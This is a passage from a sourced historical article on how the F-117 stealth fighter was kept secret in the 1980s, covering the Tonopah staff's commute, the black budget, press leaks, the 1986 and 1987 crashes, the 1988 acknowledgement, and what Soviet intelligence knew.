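Whitley first flew the F-117 at Tonopah on the night of 15 October 1982, after hydraulic or computer faults had stopped several attempts. Lockheed had built no two-seat version and the unit did not yet have a simulator, so every early pilot made his first flight alone. Because the program was secret, no reporters were there to mock the failed attempts. Whitley carried a small American flag to mark the flight, but he could not tell his family what the flag was for.

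### The working week

Most of the staff had homes in or near Las Vegas and spent the working week at Tonopah. The details below come mainly from Smith and from Air & Space Forces Magazine's 1990 visit to the wing, so they describe the late 1980s better than the first years.

- **Monday:** The night shift flew from Las Vegas to Tonopah in the afternoon on a chartered airliner. Pilots made only one flight that night and finished early, because commanders could not be sure that they had slept enough at home.
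- **Tuesday to Thursday:** Ground crews started work at about 2 p.m., overlapping with the day shift. After dark they launched and recovered two groups of aircraft, and many went to bed after sunrise. They slept in a housing area called Man Camp, 15 minutes from the main base, in locked dormitories with blacked-out windows.
- **Friday:** The night shift flew home in the morning, often after working all night, and spent the weekend awake by day with their families.

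Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the airliners were at Nellis on Monday mornings and Friday afternoons, so other staff probably kept different hours. By 1990 the contractor, Key Air, was carrying 22,000 passengers a month on 300 flights, about as many trips as 2,500 people would make if each went out and back once a week. One of the magazine's articles gives 2,500 as roughly the whole population of Tonopah, while the other gives it as the military staff alone, with another 1,000 civilians.

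To make up for the isolation, the Air Force provided a bowling alley, an Olympic pool, satellite television, and steak and lobster on Wednesdays.

The airlift hid the base from the staff's families, who lived more than 100 miles away and could not see or hear the aircraft. Whitley's wife, Ann, knew only that he left early on Monday and came back on Friday, and that she must not ask where he had been. She heard about the F-117 on the evening news in November 1988, sitting next to him, and he could still only nod. Thousands of relatives lived under the same rule. Pilots who left the unit had to sign what amounted to a promise to forget it.

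The airlift was less effective at hiding the program from people who worked at Nellis. They could see the airliners every week, and many knew where the passengers were going. The Air Force relied on their discretion, and on the fact that those who knew about the flights did not necessarily know what was at the destination.

### How many aircraft there were to hide

Ben Rich, the head of Lockheed's secret aircraft division, said in a speech at the final F-117 delivery in July 1990 that the company built about eight of the aircraft a year (Rich, 2009, *Ben Rich's "Odd-Looking Flying Machine"*). The table compares the reported numbers with a steady rate of eight a year from the first delivery in June 1982.

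| Date | Reported number | Source | At eight a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1983 | 10 in service | Air & Space Forces Magazine | 11 |
| May 1984 | 3 at Tonopah | Scott | 15 |
| August 1986 | About 25 ready for combat | Air & Space Forces Magazine | 33 |
| November 1988 | 52 delivered | The Pentagon's announcement | 51 |
| July 1990 | 59 delivered | Rich | 65 |

Most of these figures are consistent. Production slowed in the last two years, which explains the gap in 1990, and some of the aircraft delivered by 1986 may have been undergoing upgrades or training new pilots. Scott's figure for 1984 does not fit. Either most of the aircraft were elsewhere when Estes arrived, or he remembered the number wrongly. In one place, the wing's own history gives 28 October 1983 as the date the unit became ready for war, two days later than the usual date.

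Slow production made the secret easier to keep. The rate was eight aircraft a year, so the Air Force had to move a new one from California to Nevada only about every six and a half weeks.

### Building the aircraft in Burbank

Lockheed built the F-117 in a former wartime aircraft factory in Burbank, in the Los Angeles area, and hid the work behind opaque green windows. The workforce grew from about 75 people to a few thousand, all of whom needed a security clearance. Clearances took several months, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, and Rich said the problem "held us back." Lockheed put workers still waiting for clearance in a large workshop called "the icebox", where they made parts that gave no clue to the real product. Rich got clearances for the top union officials first so that they could help him manage the workforce, and he spoke personally to every worker.

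About 500 suppliers also worked on the aircraft. Lockheed took many parts from existing aircraft, including engines from the F/A-18, flight-control computers from the F-16, the navigation system from the B-52 and brakes from a Gulfstream business jet. Lockheed did this to save time and reduce risk, but it probably helped security too, because a supplier could not infer from an order for standard brakes that they were for a new kind of aircraft. Some suppliers had to know more, such as Astech/MCI, a small Californian firm that designed the flattened exhausts, which are among the F-117's most revealing features.

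The Air Force kept its own share of the work small. Five staff officers wrote the main requirements, and a team of six monitored Lockheed with very little formal reporting. Alan Brown, Lockheed's first manager for the programme, called this "delightful". The arrangement also meant there were fewer documents to leak and fewer officials to read them.

High rank did not by itself entitle an officer to know about the F-117. After the first flight in June 1981, a colonel in civilian clothes had to take film of it to Washington, and the rules required him to use a military aircraft. He recalled on the F-117 Stealth Fighter Association's website that the Pentagon had given him a code to commandeer the first one to pass through Nellis. That aircraft was carrying a three-star general and his staff to Ohio. The colonel offered the general a seat, left the staff behind and had the aircraft fly to Washington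 first. The general made several telephone calls, but nobody could tell him what was going on.

### Money hidden in the budget

Congress funded the F-117, but most members could not find out what the money was for. The government generally kept both the existence and the price of a black programme secret. Time's *Keeping Programs in the Black*, reporting on the stealth bomber, explained that only a few committee members and a handful of their staff could analyse the figures or even learn what such a budget item was for.

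The Pentagon also divided black programmes into more than 10,000 compartments, each with its own codeword, according to *The dark secret of black budget*. People with access to one compartment could not look into another. About 50 members of Congress knew a little about particular programmes, and only a handful of members and staff had broad access. That was a much smaller group than the one Perry had briefed on stealth in general in 1980.

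Outsiders could still estimate how much spending was hidden. In 1985 analysts compared the Pentagon's $302 billion spending plan with the programmes listed in it and concluded that $10 billion to $30 billion was hidden. The Center for Defense Information, a research group often critical of the government, calculated that the black budget for the coming year had grown by at least half.

Analysts could use this method to estimate how much the Pentagon was hiding, but not what it was buying. The F-117 cost $6.56 billion over roughly 12 years, or about $550 million a year, less than 0.2% of the 1985 plan. The gap between the analysts' high and low estimates was more than 30 times that annual cost. Even a correct total for the black budget would not have shown whether the Air Force had a stealth fighter in service.

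## What leaked, and why was the aircraft acknowledged in 1988?

For most of the F-117's five years of unacknowledged service, newspapers wrote about a Lockheed stealth fighter and the Pentagon refused to discuss it. The early reports gave few details. *Stealth Technology*, an article from the early 1980s that the CIA kept on file, mentioned reports of such a fighter but said that nobody had yet produced a prototype of an aircraft that radar could not detect, although the stealth prototype Have Blue had flown in 1977.

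By the spring of 1986 the press knew much more. Bill Sweetman, an aviation journalist, had published a book that placed the aircraft at Nellis and Tonopah. His Washington Post article *What You Don't See Is What You Get* (Sweetman, 1986) also gave a price and a number. The table compares what he and others had published by that summer with the facts.

| Subject | What the press reported | The facts |
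|---|---|---|
| Builder | Lockheed, in Burbank | Correct |
| Base | Nellis and the Tonopah Test Range | Correct |
| Price of each aircraft | $40 million to $50 million | $42.6 million |
| Number built | At least 50 | About 25 ready for combat in August 1986, and perhaps 33 delivered |
| Name | F-19 | F-117A |
| Shape | Smooth and streamlined | Flat, angled panels |

Reporters were good at finding out facts that thousands of workers, suppliers and airmen had to know, such as where the aircraft came from and where it went. They had much less success with its shape, because the Air Force kept the aircraft in hangars by day and flew it at night.

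### The F-19 in the toy shops

The name F-19 came from a gap in the official numbering. American fighters had taken consecutive numbers since 1962, but the series went from the F/A-18 to the F-20. The Air Force had skipped 19 because Northrop wanted the number 20 for its own fighter, but reporters assumed that the missing number belonged to the secret aircraft. The real designation, F-117, was outside the sequence, so nobody could have worked it out by counting.

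In 1986 the Testor company of Rockford, Illinois, began selling a plastic kit of the F-19. Its designers assumed that an aircraft meant to deflect radar would be sleek, so they made the model look somewhat like Lockheed's SR-71 spy plane, according to Air & Space Magazine's *A Short (Very Short) History of the F-19*. Testor claimed that the 12-inch model was 80% accurate, but it looked nothing like the real aircraft. The Air Force would not comment, and Time reported high sales among the Lockheed workers who had helped to build the F-117.

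Testor's reasoning was sensible, because a smooth shape can be very stealthy and an outsider couldn't have known that software limits had led Lockheed to use flat panels. Even a correct explanation of stealth could mislead readers. Sweetman wrote that ordinary aircraft are ideal radar targets because they present large flat surfaces at right angles to the incoming waves. A reader might well conclude that a stealth designer would get rid of flat surfaces, but Lockheed had kept them and tilted them.

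The Los Angeles Times' *No Plans for Tiny Bombers* reports that Testor sold 750,000 kits of its stealth aircraft model in 1986 and 1987, helped by members of Congress who talked about it on television. One of them, Ron Wyden, asked Lockheed's chairman why congressmen could not see an aircraft that was on sale as a toy. Officials had good reason not to dispute the model's accuracy, because doing so would have confirmed that a real aircraft existed.

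### Lockheed's missing documents

A congressional inquiry brought the aircraft closer to official confirmation. In June 1986 Representative John Dingell, who chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee and its investigations subcommittee, wrote to Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger that hundreds of secret and top secret documents seemed to be missing from a Lockheed plant in California. The letter gave no details, but congressional sources told reporters that the work at issue concerned a stealth fighter. Stars and Stripes (1986) noted that the Pentagon had long acknowledged a stealth bomber but still refused to confirm that it had ordered any work on a fighter.

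At a hearing on 24 July, Lockheed's chairman, Lawrence Kitchen, admitted "internal laxness" but said early indications were that no secrets had actually been compromised, according to Stars and Stripes' *1,000 stealth secrets may be lost* (1986). It also emerged at the hearing that an employee had taken plans of the stealth fighter home to impress his girlfriend. She reported him to the company and he lost his job, according to the newspaper report *Pentagon holds back 'stealth' progress cash*. The missing items reportedly included blueprints, photographs and films, some of which Lockheed had been unable to find since 1983, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Secret Data Loss Brings Halt in Lockheed Funds*.

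The Pentagon withheld part of Lockheed's payments until the company improved its security. Donald Hicks, an undersecretary of defence, told the subcommittee he had no information that anyone outside had obtained the documents. He admitted he could not rule it out, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Missing Stealth Data Believed Not in Soviet Hands*.

The best account of the problem comes from the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited the government for Congress. GAO's *Information Security* (1986) criticised Lockheed's poor document control and argued that the Pentagon needed to inspect special access contracts. A follow-up under the same title, GAO's *Information Security* (1987), reports that Lockheed's first inventory, in July 1986, found 1,460 cases in which the records and the documents did not match. Lockheed doubted the quality of that count and started again. The second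 inventory covered more than 58,000 documents and found 4,343 discrepancies.

Lockheed located 925 of these documents and explained most of the others, leaving 586 unresolved. But the most common explanation was weak. In 1,461 cases, the people responsible believed they had accidentally destroyed the document along with other papers. The Pentagon's security representative at the plant would not accept this without records, and he counted 2,192 documents as unresolved. The investigations were also sometimes careless. One report that was supposed to account for copy 19 of a document instead accounted for copy 20 twice, once as destroyed and once as transferred to another company.

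Neither Lockheed nor the Pentagon found evidence that a spy had taken any of the documents missing from the records. GAO could not judge how much damage a loss would have done, because the Pentagon had asked Lockheed not to give the auditors the information they needed about the programme. GAO followed the secrecy rules in its own publication, which calls the work only "a special access program" and never mentions an aircraft.

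### The crash near Bakersfield

Major Ross Mulhare took off from Tonopah at 1:13 a.m. on 11 July 1986 for a solo training flight. He had told a colleague that he was tired and "couldn't shake it". About half an hour into the flight, his F-117 went into a steep dive and hit a hillside in the Sequoia National Forest, about 15 miles north-east of Bakersfield, California, killing him. The crash started a fire that burned 150 acres and drew about 100 firefighters, so the Air Force could not keep the accident secret.

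The fullest account is Richelson's *When Secrets Crash* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2001). The Air Force posted guards with automatic rifles around the crash site, kept firefighters outside the cordon and restricted the airspace. The X-Hunters, a group that researches aircraft crash sites, add that local firefighters had to sign agreements not to reveal what they had seen. The recovery team searched 1,000 feet beyond the last recognisable debris, then dug up and sifted the soil. On 23 July it used explosives to free pieces buried in the hillside.

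These measures protected the design secret, since a foreign laboratory could have learned something about the absorbent material from even a fragment of the skin. They also showed that the wreck was special. After a crash, the Air Force usually identifies the type of aircraft, so its silence about this one, together with the armed guards and a declared "national security area", made a stealth aircraft the obvious guess.

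Official answers narrowed the guess further. In 1986, high-level Air Force officials said that the aircraft was not a stealth bomber, but declined to comment when reporters asked whether it was a stealth fighter. The Air Force's head of public affairs also said that it was "definitely not a bomber". Brown's 1980 rules had depended on officials refusing every question about a particular aircraft. Because officials had now denied one possibility, their refusal to discuss the other suggested that it was correct.

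Mulhare had told his family and friends that he flew F-5E fighters in mock combat against other American pilots. Officials at Nellis contradicted this story by saying that he did not belong to the squadrons that did such work. They confirmed that he belonged to the 4450th Tactical Group and said that all information about the group was classified. Reporters now had the unit's name, which became important the following year.

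The next day's newspapers identified the aircraft correctly, apart from its name. "It is clearly the F-19 that crashed", an investigator on Dingell's subcommittee told the Los Angeles Times (*Stealth Jet Believed to Have Crashed*). The inquiry into the missing documents had given reporters a congressional source who knew about the fighter and was willing to talk. An Air Force source wrongly told the paper that the aircraft had exploded in mid-air and that a pilot flying alongside had seen it. Mulhare was flying alone, and his aircraft broke up when it hit the ground. It is unknown whether the source was mistaken or meant to mislead.

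### Did the Air Force plant old wreckage?

Richelson writes that the recovery team had another aircraft broken up, an F-101 Voodoo that had crashed more than two decades earlier, and scattered the pieces over the hillside to mislead anyone who came searching. Many later accounts repeat this, but Richelson names no source, and the X-Hunters don't mention it in their description of the clean-up.

The Air Force withdrew its guards from the site on 7 August. The next day a reporter and a photographer from KERO-TV in Bakersfield flew there by helicopter, expecting to find nothing, and found many pieces of debris within 150 feet of a landing pad that the Air Force had built. They filled three bags, showed the contents on the evening news and handed them to the Air Force. A spokesman said that experts would examine the pieces as a precaution, but that there were no immediate plans to go back for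 more.

If the pieces came from an old F-101, that would explain why they lay on ground a team had just sifted and why the Air Force was so calm. But they lay around the pad from which helicopters had presumably carried off the wreckage, so crews may have dropped them while loading. The F-101 story is plausible but unconfirmed.

### About fifty aircraft

In August 1986 the Washington Post quoted unnamed defence sources as saying that about 50 stealth fighters were ready for combat. The true figure was roughly half that, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Within days the Sacramento Bee described the facilities at Tonopah.

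Sweetman had already written "at least 50" in the same newspaper in May, and in October 1987 the Los Angeles Times still reported about 50 aircraft at a secret base in Nevada. At Lockheed's rate of production, deliveries should have risen from about 31 to about 43 between those dates. The press figure stayed the same, and the fleet did not reach it until 1988. Reporters may have been repeating one another, or their sources may have confused the 59 aircraft on order with the number in service.

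Despite the error, any reader who believed the Post could learn from the words "operational" and "ready for combat" that the United States had the aircraft.

### Two crashes in six days

On the evening of 14 October 1987, Major Michael Stewart died when his F-117 crashed inside the Nellis range, where no outsiders were watching. The Air Force announced nothing until news agencies telephoned the next day, and then issued a five-sentence statement. The Pentagon said, "There is a plane that is missing", and that it was saying nothing more. The Air Force's internal accident report, by contrast, ran to 322 pages.

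The searchers spent much of the night looking in the wrong place and found the wreck only the following afternoon. Their leader, Roger Locher, later said they could have found it much earlier if they had known that a pilot had seen a flash and that an American satellite had detected a hot spot in the same area.

Nellis released less information than it had in 1986. A spokesman said he had been told to release only the pilot's name and home base, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AF Gives Few Details on Crash of Secret Plane* (1987). He would not name Stewart's unit, though Nellis normally named the unit after a crash. The Air Force had probably learned from the Mulhare case how much a unit's name could reveal. The secrecy made little difference, since unnamed Pentagon sources told reporters within a day that the aircraft was a stealth fighter like the one that had crashed in California.

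The unit's name came out anyway six days later, on 20 October, after the engine of an A-7 failed at 31,000 feet near Indianapolis. The pilot, Major Bruce Teagarden, tried to reach the airport and ejected when he could not. The aircraft hit the front of a hotel and killed at least nine people. Reports that day, including the Los Angeles Times' *Military Jet Hits Hotel in Indianapolis; 9 Die*, identified his unit as the 4450th Tactical Group, which had also been Mulhare's.

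A military spokesman said that Teagarden had been testing the aircraft's electronic systems on the way from Pittsburgh to Nellis. This was the unit's cover story, now used to explain a fatal accident. Another spokesman called the flight a test mission but said that Teagarden had flown to Pittsburgh on the Friday and left on the Monday. Pittsburgh is 70 miles from his home town, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Air Force Jet Slams Into Airport Hotel, Killing 9* (1987). The schedule looks more like a weekend at home than a test programme, though pilots do log training hours on such trips.

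Reporters now had a reason to ask why one secretive unit flew both old A-7s and, apparently, stealth fighters. According to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1987), the Indianapolis Star mistakenly linked the unit to the stealth bomber, and its source wrongly suspected that the A-7s tested electronics for the stealth programme. That suspicion seems to have come from the unit's cover story, which said the A-7s were used for avionics tests. Other experts came much closer to the truth. They noticed that the group apparently flew the only A-7s left in the active Air Force and suggested that its pilots used them to practise attacks by day, since the stealth fighters flew only at night.

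### Did officials lie?

In statements that newspapers printed at the time, Air Force spokesmen refused to confirm the fighter, declined to identify the aircraft that had crashed, or said they could not discuss the 4450th. None of them stated that the United States had no stealth fighter, although later accounts often claim that the Air Force denied the F-117's existence until 1988.

The false information that officials gave out was about what people and aircraft were doing. Air traffic controllers following Mulhare's flight believed they were tracking an A-7 because the Air Force had told them so. The public heard in 1987 that Teagarden was testing electronics. A flat denial would have been riskier than either story, as it would have been in 1980, because people in Congress could have exposed it. Dingell's subcommittee was already angry about how Lockheed and the Pentagon had handled the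 programme.

In March 1986, before the first fatal crash, Aviation Week made a more serious accusation. Quoting officials involved in the project, it reported that the Pentagon and the CIA had set up a disinformation programme to keep weapons data from the Soviet Union. The disinformation covered 15 to 20 programmes, including the stealth fighter and the stealth bomber, according to the Los Angeles Times' summary in *The Nation* (1986). According to Time's *Sorry, Wrong Numbers*, Aviation Week also reported that the Defense Department had misrepresented performance figures and other technical data for more than two years. If so, the American public and Congress were among those deceived. Four senators took the matter to the Senate's intelligence committee.

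This claim comes from one magazine, which cited unnamed officials, and nobody has traced a particular falsehood about the F-117 to such a programme. The best-known errors have simpler explanations. The name F-19 came from a gap in the numbering, and Testor's designers worked out the model's shape by reasoning. If the programme did exist, the story about it may have helped it, because a Soviet analyst who read that some published figures were false had reason to doubt the accurate ones too.

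### A briefing that had to wait for the election

In October 1988 the Pentagon prepared to unveil the aircraft at a press briefing, then abruptly called it off. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Protests Shelve Stealth Fighter Briefing*, congressional sources said the plan had received a strong push from Vice President George Bush's presidential campaign and from the campaign of Chic Hecht, a Republican senator from Nevada, where the F-117s were based.

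In 1980, Reagan had accused Carter's government of giving away stealth for votes. Now Sam Nunn and Les Aspin, the Democrats who chaired the two Armed Services committees, warned Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci that the briefing could harm national security and look like a political use of a military project. Democrats also promised to read Reagan's 1980 words back to Bush and Hecht if it went ahead. Some people in the Air Force objected too, because they thought the information would help adversaries.

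Dan Howard, the Pentagon's spokesman, would not admit that anyone had planned a full briefing and said that politics did not influence such decisions. According to the Los Angeles Times editorial *High Invisibility*, the Air Force denied ever planning an announcement. That is hard to believe, since Hecht had already scheduled a press conference, with photographs of the aircraft, for the same time as the announcement. His preparations show that a candidate in a close race knew about the plan, but not that the Pentagon chose the date to help him. The people who said it had were mostly Democrats.

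Carlucci then said there would be no announcement until after the election. Americans voted on 8 November, and Howard presented the F-117 on 10 November. There is therefore good evidence that the Pentagon held the news until after the vote, but Democrats prompted the delay because they feared an earlier announcement would help Bush.

### Why the Air Force wanted it in the open

Howard said the Air Force acknowledged the F-117 because it needed to fly the aircraft by day to fit it into operations with other units, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Stealth Jet Unveiled; It's Been Flying 5 Years*. Practising with other squadrons would have been difficult while they were not allowed to see the aircraft.

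Later events support Howard's account. By mid-December the F-117s at Tonopah were flying in daylight, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Wraps Off, Stealth Joins Day Shift* (1988). By the summer of 1990 the unit had taken part in three of the Air Force's large combat exercises. Its commander, Anthony Tolin, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that a first flight in a single-seat aircraft was much easier "if you can see outside". The main cause of both fatal crashes was spatial disorientation, in which a pilot loses track of the aircraft's position and motion. Darkness makes this more likely. Howard did not give the accidents as a reason for the change, but they must have strengthened the case for daytime training.

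A second explanation is money. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's history of the unit, the Defense Department decided that, with so much already in print, it could no longer justify the expense of keeping the programme completely hidden. Acknowledging the aircraft probably helped later budgets more than the next year's, because staff still commuted by chartered airliner and still could not talk about their work. Large savings had to wait for a move to an ordinary base, which the Air Force planned for 1992.

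A third reason, according to unnamed defence officials, was that the Air Force was going to show the B-2 bomber to the public on 22 November. Reporters at that event would have asked about the fighter, and spokesmen would have had to refuse to discuss it while presenting another stealth aircraft.

The secret was also getting harder to keep. In the weeks before the cancelled briefing, Lockheed production workers had sued the company over illnesses they blamed on the aircraft's materials, and the case drew more attention to what they were building. The Tonopah Times-Bonanza printed "Surprise, Surprise—It Exists" on its front page the day after the announcement.

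### What stayed secret until 1990

Howard named the aircraft's maker and base, and gave the dates of its first flight and operational readiness and the numbers ordered and delivered. He confirmed three crashes but did not give the date or place of the first. He and the Air Force officials with him would not discuss the aircraft's cost, dimensions, speed, combat role or materials, or name its main subcontractors.

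They also released one photograph, taken from an oblique angle. It revealed the flat panels, which ruled out the rumored F-19 design, but it made the aircraft's proportions hard to judge. The Associated Press compared the aircraft to a small space shuttle with swept wings and a V-shaped tail. An engineer estimating the radar cross section would have needed the outline from above or below, because the angles of the edges determine where much of the reflection goes.

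Daytime flying exposed the aircraft's outline within six months. On 1 May 1989 Aviation Week put a telephoto picture of an F-117 near Edwards Air Force Base on its cover. Some of the editors considered the picture too grainy to use, according to Aviation Week's *From The Archives*, but it showed the full silhouette, including the sweep of the wings and the W-shaped rear edge. The magazine's engineering editors estimated the wing's proportions from it and suggested that the sharp sweep reduced aerodynamic efficiency but might also reduce the aircraft's radar cross section from some directions. The Air Force could train in daylight and keep the outline secret only as long as nobody with a long lens stood near the flight path.

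The F-117 was used in combat before the public saw one up close. In December 1989, F-117s flew from Tonopah to Panama by night and bombed a field beside a barracks, according to the Los Angeles Times' *1st Combat for Stealth Fighter*. Four months later, on 21 April 1990, two F-117s landed at Nellis in front of a crowd that included families of the unit's staff. Gregos, a visitor, recalls in *First Public Display of the F-117 at Nellis AFB* that ropes kept people about 30 feet away and guards stood by with rifles and German shepherds.

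The Air Force now released the F-117's dimensions. The aircraft was 65 feet 11 inches long, with a wingspan of 43 feet 4 inches, slightly larger than an F-15 fighter. The Air Force had also recently published the programme's cost. Officials still would not say whether the pilots used night-vision goggles or what weapons the aircraft carried, although two F-117s had each dropped a 2,000-pound bomb in Panama. Air & Space Forces Magazine's reporter had to guess at visible features, and could not tell whether a point on top of the canopy was a periscope or a lamp for refuelling.

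Details of the F-117's performance stayed secret longest, even inside the Air Force. When the aircraft left for the Persian Gulf later in 1990, the tanker crews who refuelled them on the way did not receive the F-117's refuelling data.

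## What did Soviet, American and allied intelligence know?

Most of the evidence about what the Soviet Union knew comes from American sources. The CIA has released all or part of three studies, from 1984, 1985 and 1988, in which American analysts estimated how well the Soviet Union understood stealth and what it could do to counter it. Any reports on the F-117 by Soviet spies and satellite analysts remain in closed Russian archives. The available Soviet sources are mainly published military articles, which could not include secret intelligence.

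Another weakness of the American studies is that some of the CIA's analysts probably did not know what the F-117 looked like, so they could not have judged whether a Soviet writer had the right picture of it.

### A Soviet officer's account from 1983

In March 1983, seven months before the first F-117 unit was ready for war, a journal of the Soviet air defence forces published *On the Program to Design 'Invisible' Aircraft* (Ionov, 1983). Ionov wrote that Lockheed was building stealth reconnaissance aircraft under the designation CSIRS. The table compares his description with the F-117.

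| Subject | Ionov, March 1983 | The F-117 |
|---|---|---|
| Builder | Lockheed | Lockheed |
| Number | 29 under construction | 59 built for service by 1990, of which perhaps six had arrived by March 1983 |
| Role | Reconnaissance | Attack |
| Engines | One | Two |
| Size | Like an F-18 fighter or somewhat smaller | Slightly larger than an F-15 |
| Shape | A delta with exceptionally smooth contours | Flat, angled panels |
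| Tail | Rudders leaning inwards | Fins leaning outwards in a V |

Ionov was more accurate on general principles. He explained that designers shape an aircraft to reflect radar away from its source, cover it with absorbent materials and cool the exhaust by mixing it with air. By his figures, weakening the radar echo by 12 decibels (about 16-fold) halves the detection range, and weakening it by 20 decibels (100-fold) cuts the range by nearly two-thirds. Both figures agree with the rule that detection range varies with the fourth root of echo strength.

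The American translators mistranslated this part because the Russian abbreviation for radar cross section, EPR, also stands for electron paramagnetic resonance, a laboratory technique. Anyone who relied on their version would have read that designers make stealth aircraft smaller to reduce their paramagnetic resonance.

Although Ionov reported that 29 aircraft were under construction, he concluded that stealth research was still experimental. He thought the American administration was mainly interested in a bomber, which he expected to enter service in about 1991 if development succeeded. Brown's 1980 press conference had left most American reporters with the same impression.

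Ionov's article is labelled as based on the foreign press. Soviet military authors often wrote this way because censors kept them from using secret sources, so the article suggests the minimum that Moscow knew, and Moscow may have known more. An ordinary air defence officer who read it in his professional journal would have known that stealth worked and that Lockheed was building something, but he would have had no reason to expect it to fly over his radar site that year.

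Soviet writers paid more attention to stealth as the decade went on. In 1986 the armed forces newspaper, Krasnaya Zvezda, published an article on why the Pentagon needed "invisibility", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Stealth in the Nick of Time* (1986). The newspaper accused the American government of planning to use stealth to wear down the Soviet economy by forcing it to spend more on defence. Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, a former chief of the Soviet general staff, also told the newspaper that new conventional weapons would change how armies fight. *Stealth in the Nick of Time* interprets this as a reference to stealth, but that is less certain. Ogarkov did not mention stealth, and he described weapons that would be far more destructive, a description that fits accurate long-range missiles better than aircraft that are hard to see.

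Wavell Room's *Moscow's Perspectives on the Evolution of US Stealth Technology* found that other Soviet military commentators disagreed in the late 1980s about how serious the threat was. Some expressed confidence that existing Soviet air defences could deal with stealth aircraft, while others wrote that the country urgently needed to catch up. Either group may have written things it didn't believe, the first to reassure the public and the second to get funding.

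### How the CIA measured Soviet reading

In August 1988, three months before the Pentagon acknowledged the F-117, the CIA finished *US Stealth Programs and Technology*, a ten-page study of how the Soviet Union used the Western press. The CIA examined which American and European press reports Soviet publications on stealth cited. According to The National Interest's *Desperate for Intel, the Soviets Carefully Read One Western Reporter*, 40% of these citations were to the aviation journalist Bill Sweetman.

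The National Interest takes this as a sign that the Soviets learned about stealth largely by reading magazines and hobby books. The figure cannot show that, because a Soviet engineer who had learned something from a stolen document still needed a public source to cite in print, and a respected Western journalist was an obvious choice. CIA analysts gave a broader explanation. In the passage that Wavell Room quotes, they wrote that the Soviets probably had a good understanding of American stealth programmes, and credited this to acquired Western technology and Soviet research as well as the press.

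The figure does show that Soviet specialists were reading Sweetman, who knew who built the F-117 and where it was based. He also told his readers that the Pentagon "bluntly refuses to acknowledge that the plane exists at all", so they had reason not to take official silence as evidence that there was no plane. Anyone in Moscow who trusted him knew most of the possession secret two years before the US government officially told the American public.

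Someone could understand the programmes well without understanding the aircraft. The press reports that Soviet authors cited had its shape wrong, so an engineer who calculated the radar cross section of a smooth "F-19" would not have obtained the F-117's.

### What Soviet engineers could do themselves

The Soviets understood the theory behind stealth. Ufimtsev's equations for edge reflections were Soviet work, and American officials kept collecting other Soviet writing on the subject. In November 1981 a government translation service issued a 119-page English version of Stepanov's *Antiradar Camouflage* (1981). The CIA's *Soviet Work on Radar Cross Section Reduction* (1984) reviewed the open literature and concluded that the Soviets understood the theory about as well as the Americans did.

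The Soviets were much further behind in applying it. In the same paper, CIA analysts were "certain" that the Soviet Union had no stealth programme in the 1970s, meaning one that combined shaping with absorbent materials to produce a truly low-observable aircraft. For 20 years Soviet engineers had put absorbent coatings on submarines, missile warheads and aircraft, with modest success. The analysts thought more intensive research had probably begun in the early 1980s because the Americans were so obviously interested in stealth. Most of the pages that might give their evidence are still classified.

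They expected the Soviets to treat existing aircraft and cruise missiles with radar-absorbent materials during the 1980s, reducing their frontal radar cross section by a factor of ten. That would bring bombers to about one square metre and fighters to a fraction of a square metre. A fighter with a cross section of 0.1 square metres would still have a hundred times the cross section commonly quoted for Lockheed's F-117, and a radar would detect it about three times as far away.

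The CIA admitted that it might not notice a Soviet stealth programme until it was well advanced. Coatings barely change an aircraft's appearance, so photographs would not reveal them. In February 1986 an industry newsletter reported that American satellites had photographed an aircraft that some analysts took for a Soviet stealth prototype, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet 'Stealth' Plane Believed Spotted*. The CIA also said in its August 1988 study that the Soviets might have reached the prototype stage.

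Later events suggest that both were too pessimistic. Russia's first stealth fighter prototype did not appear until more than 20 years later. Wavell Room reports that in September 1991 the Soviet defence minister, Yevgeny Shaposhnikov, said that others were "far ahead of us" and named American stealth as his example. He was asking for faster research, which gave him a reason to stress the gap, but he seems unlikely to have said this if the Soviet Union had a working stealth fighter.

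In these papers, the CIA therefore seems to have been right about Soviet theory but to have overestimated Soviet engineering. Both countries could use published equations to estimate an aircraft's radar echo, but the equations did not show how to make an absorbent coating or a flight-control computer that could keep an unstable, faceted aircraft in the air.

### Espionage

The Soviet Union had a large organisation for obtaining information that was not public. The Military Industrial Commission (VPK, from its Russian initials) oversaw the collection of Western technology and its use by the twelve ministries involved in military production, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Moscow's Technology Parasites*. The Soviet effort to acquire American and other Western defence technology had been growing since the late 1960s.

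Radar-absorbent materials were the natural stealth technology for the Soviet Union to steal. The CIA noted in 1984 that progress with them had come largely by trial and error. A stolen formula could therefore save years of experiments, which a stolen equation could not. The analysts wrote that technology useful for reducing radar cross section had already reached the Soviet Union. They also thought the Western composite materials that interested the Soviets could help with stealth, though the Soviets probably wanted them for other aerospace uses.

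Two American engineers became the best-known espionage cases connected with stealth. Neither is known to have given away the F-117.

William Bell worked on radars at Hughes Aircraft in California. He had money problems, and a neighbour, Marian Zacharski, paid him for secret documents. Zacharski represented a Polish machinery company and was also a Polish intelligence officer, whose service shared its finds with Moscow. By the time the FBI caught them in 1981, Bell had passed on material about several weapons, including the F-15's radar and a "quiet" radar intended for the B-1 and the stealth bomber. A quiet radar sends out signals that an enemy has trouble noticing, which matters for a stealth aircraft because its own transmissions can give it away. But the F-117 carried no radar, so Soviet engineers would have learned little about it from the documents.

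Thomas Cavanagh was an engineer at Northrop, which was building the stealth bomber. In 1984 he tried to sell secrets to the Soviet Union, but the men who met him were FBI agents posing as Soviet officers. They arrested him in December after he handed over stealth documents, and in 1985 a judge sentenced him to life in prison. The documents never reached Moscow, and they concerned Northrop's aircraft, which had a different shape and a different design team from the F-117.

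The documents missing from Lockheed would have been much more valuable, but investigators found no sign that a spy had taken them. Court cases are also a biased sample of espionage, since they include only people who were caught. The known cases show that Soviet and Polish intelligence wanted material related to stealth and could find Americans willing to sell it, but it remains unknown whether anyone sold them information about the F-117.

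### Hiding from satellites

A satellite could have shown Moscow the aircraft's true outline, which the journalists didn't know. Fortunately for the Air Force, a satellite's path is predictable. Its orbit stays almost fixed while the Earth turns beneath it, so anyone who tracks it can calculate when it will next pass over a given place.

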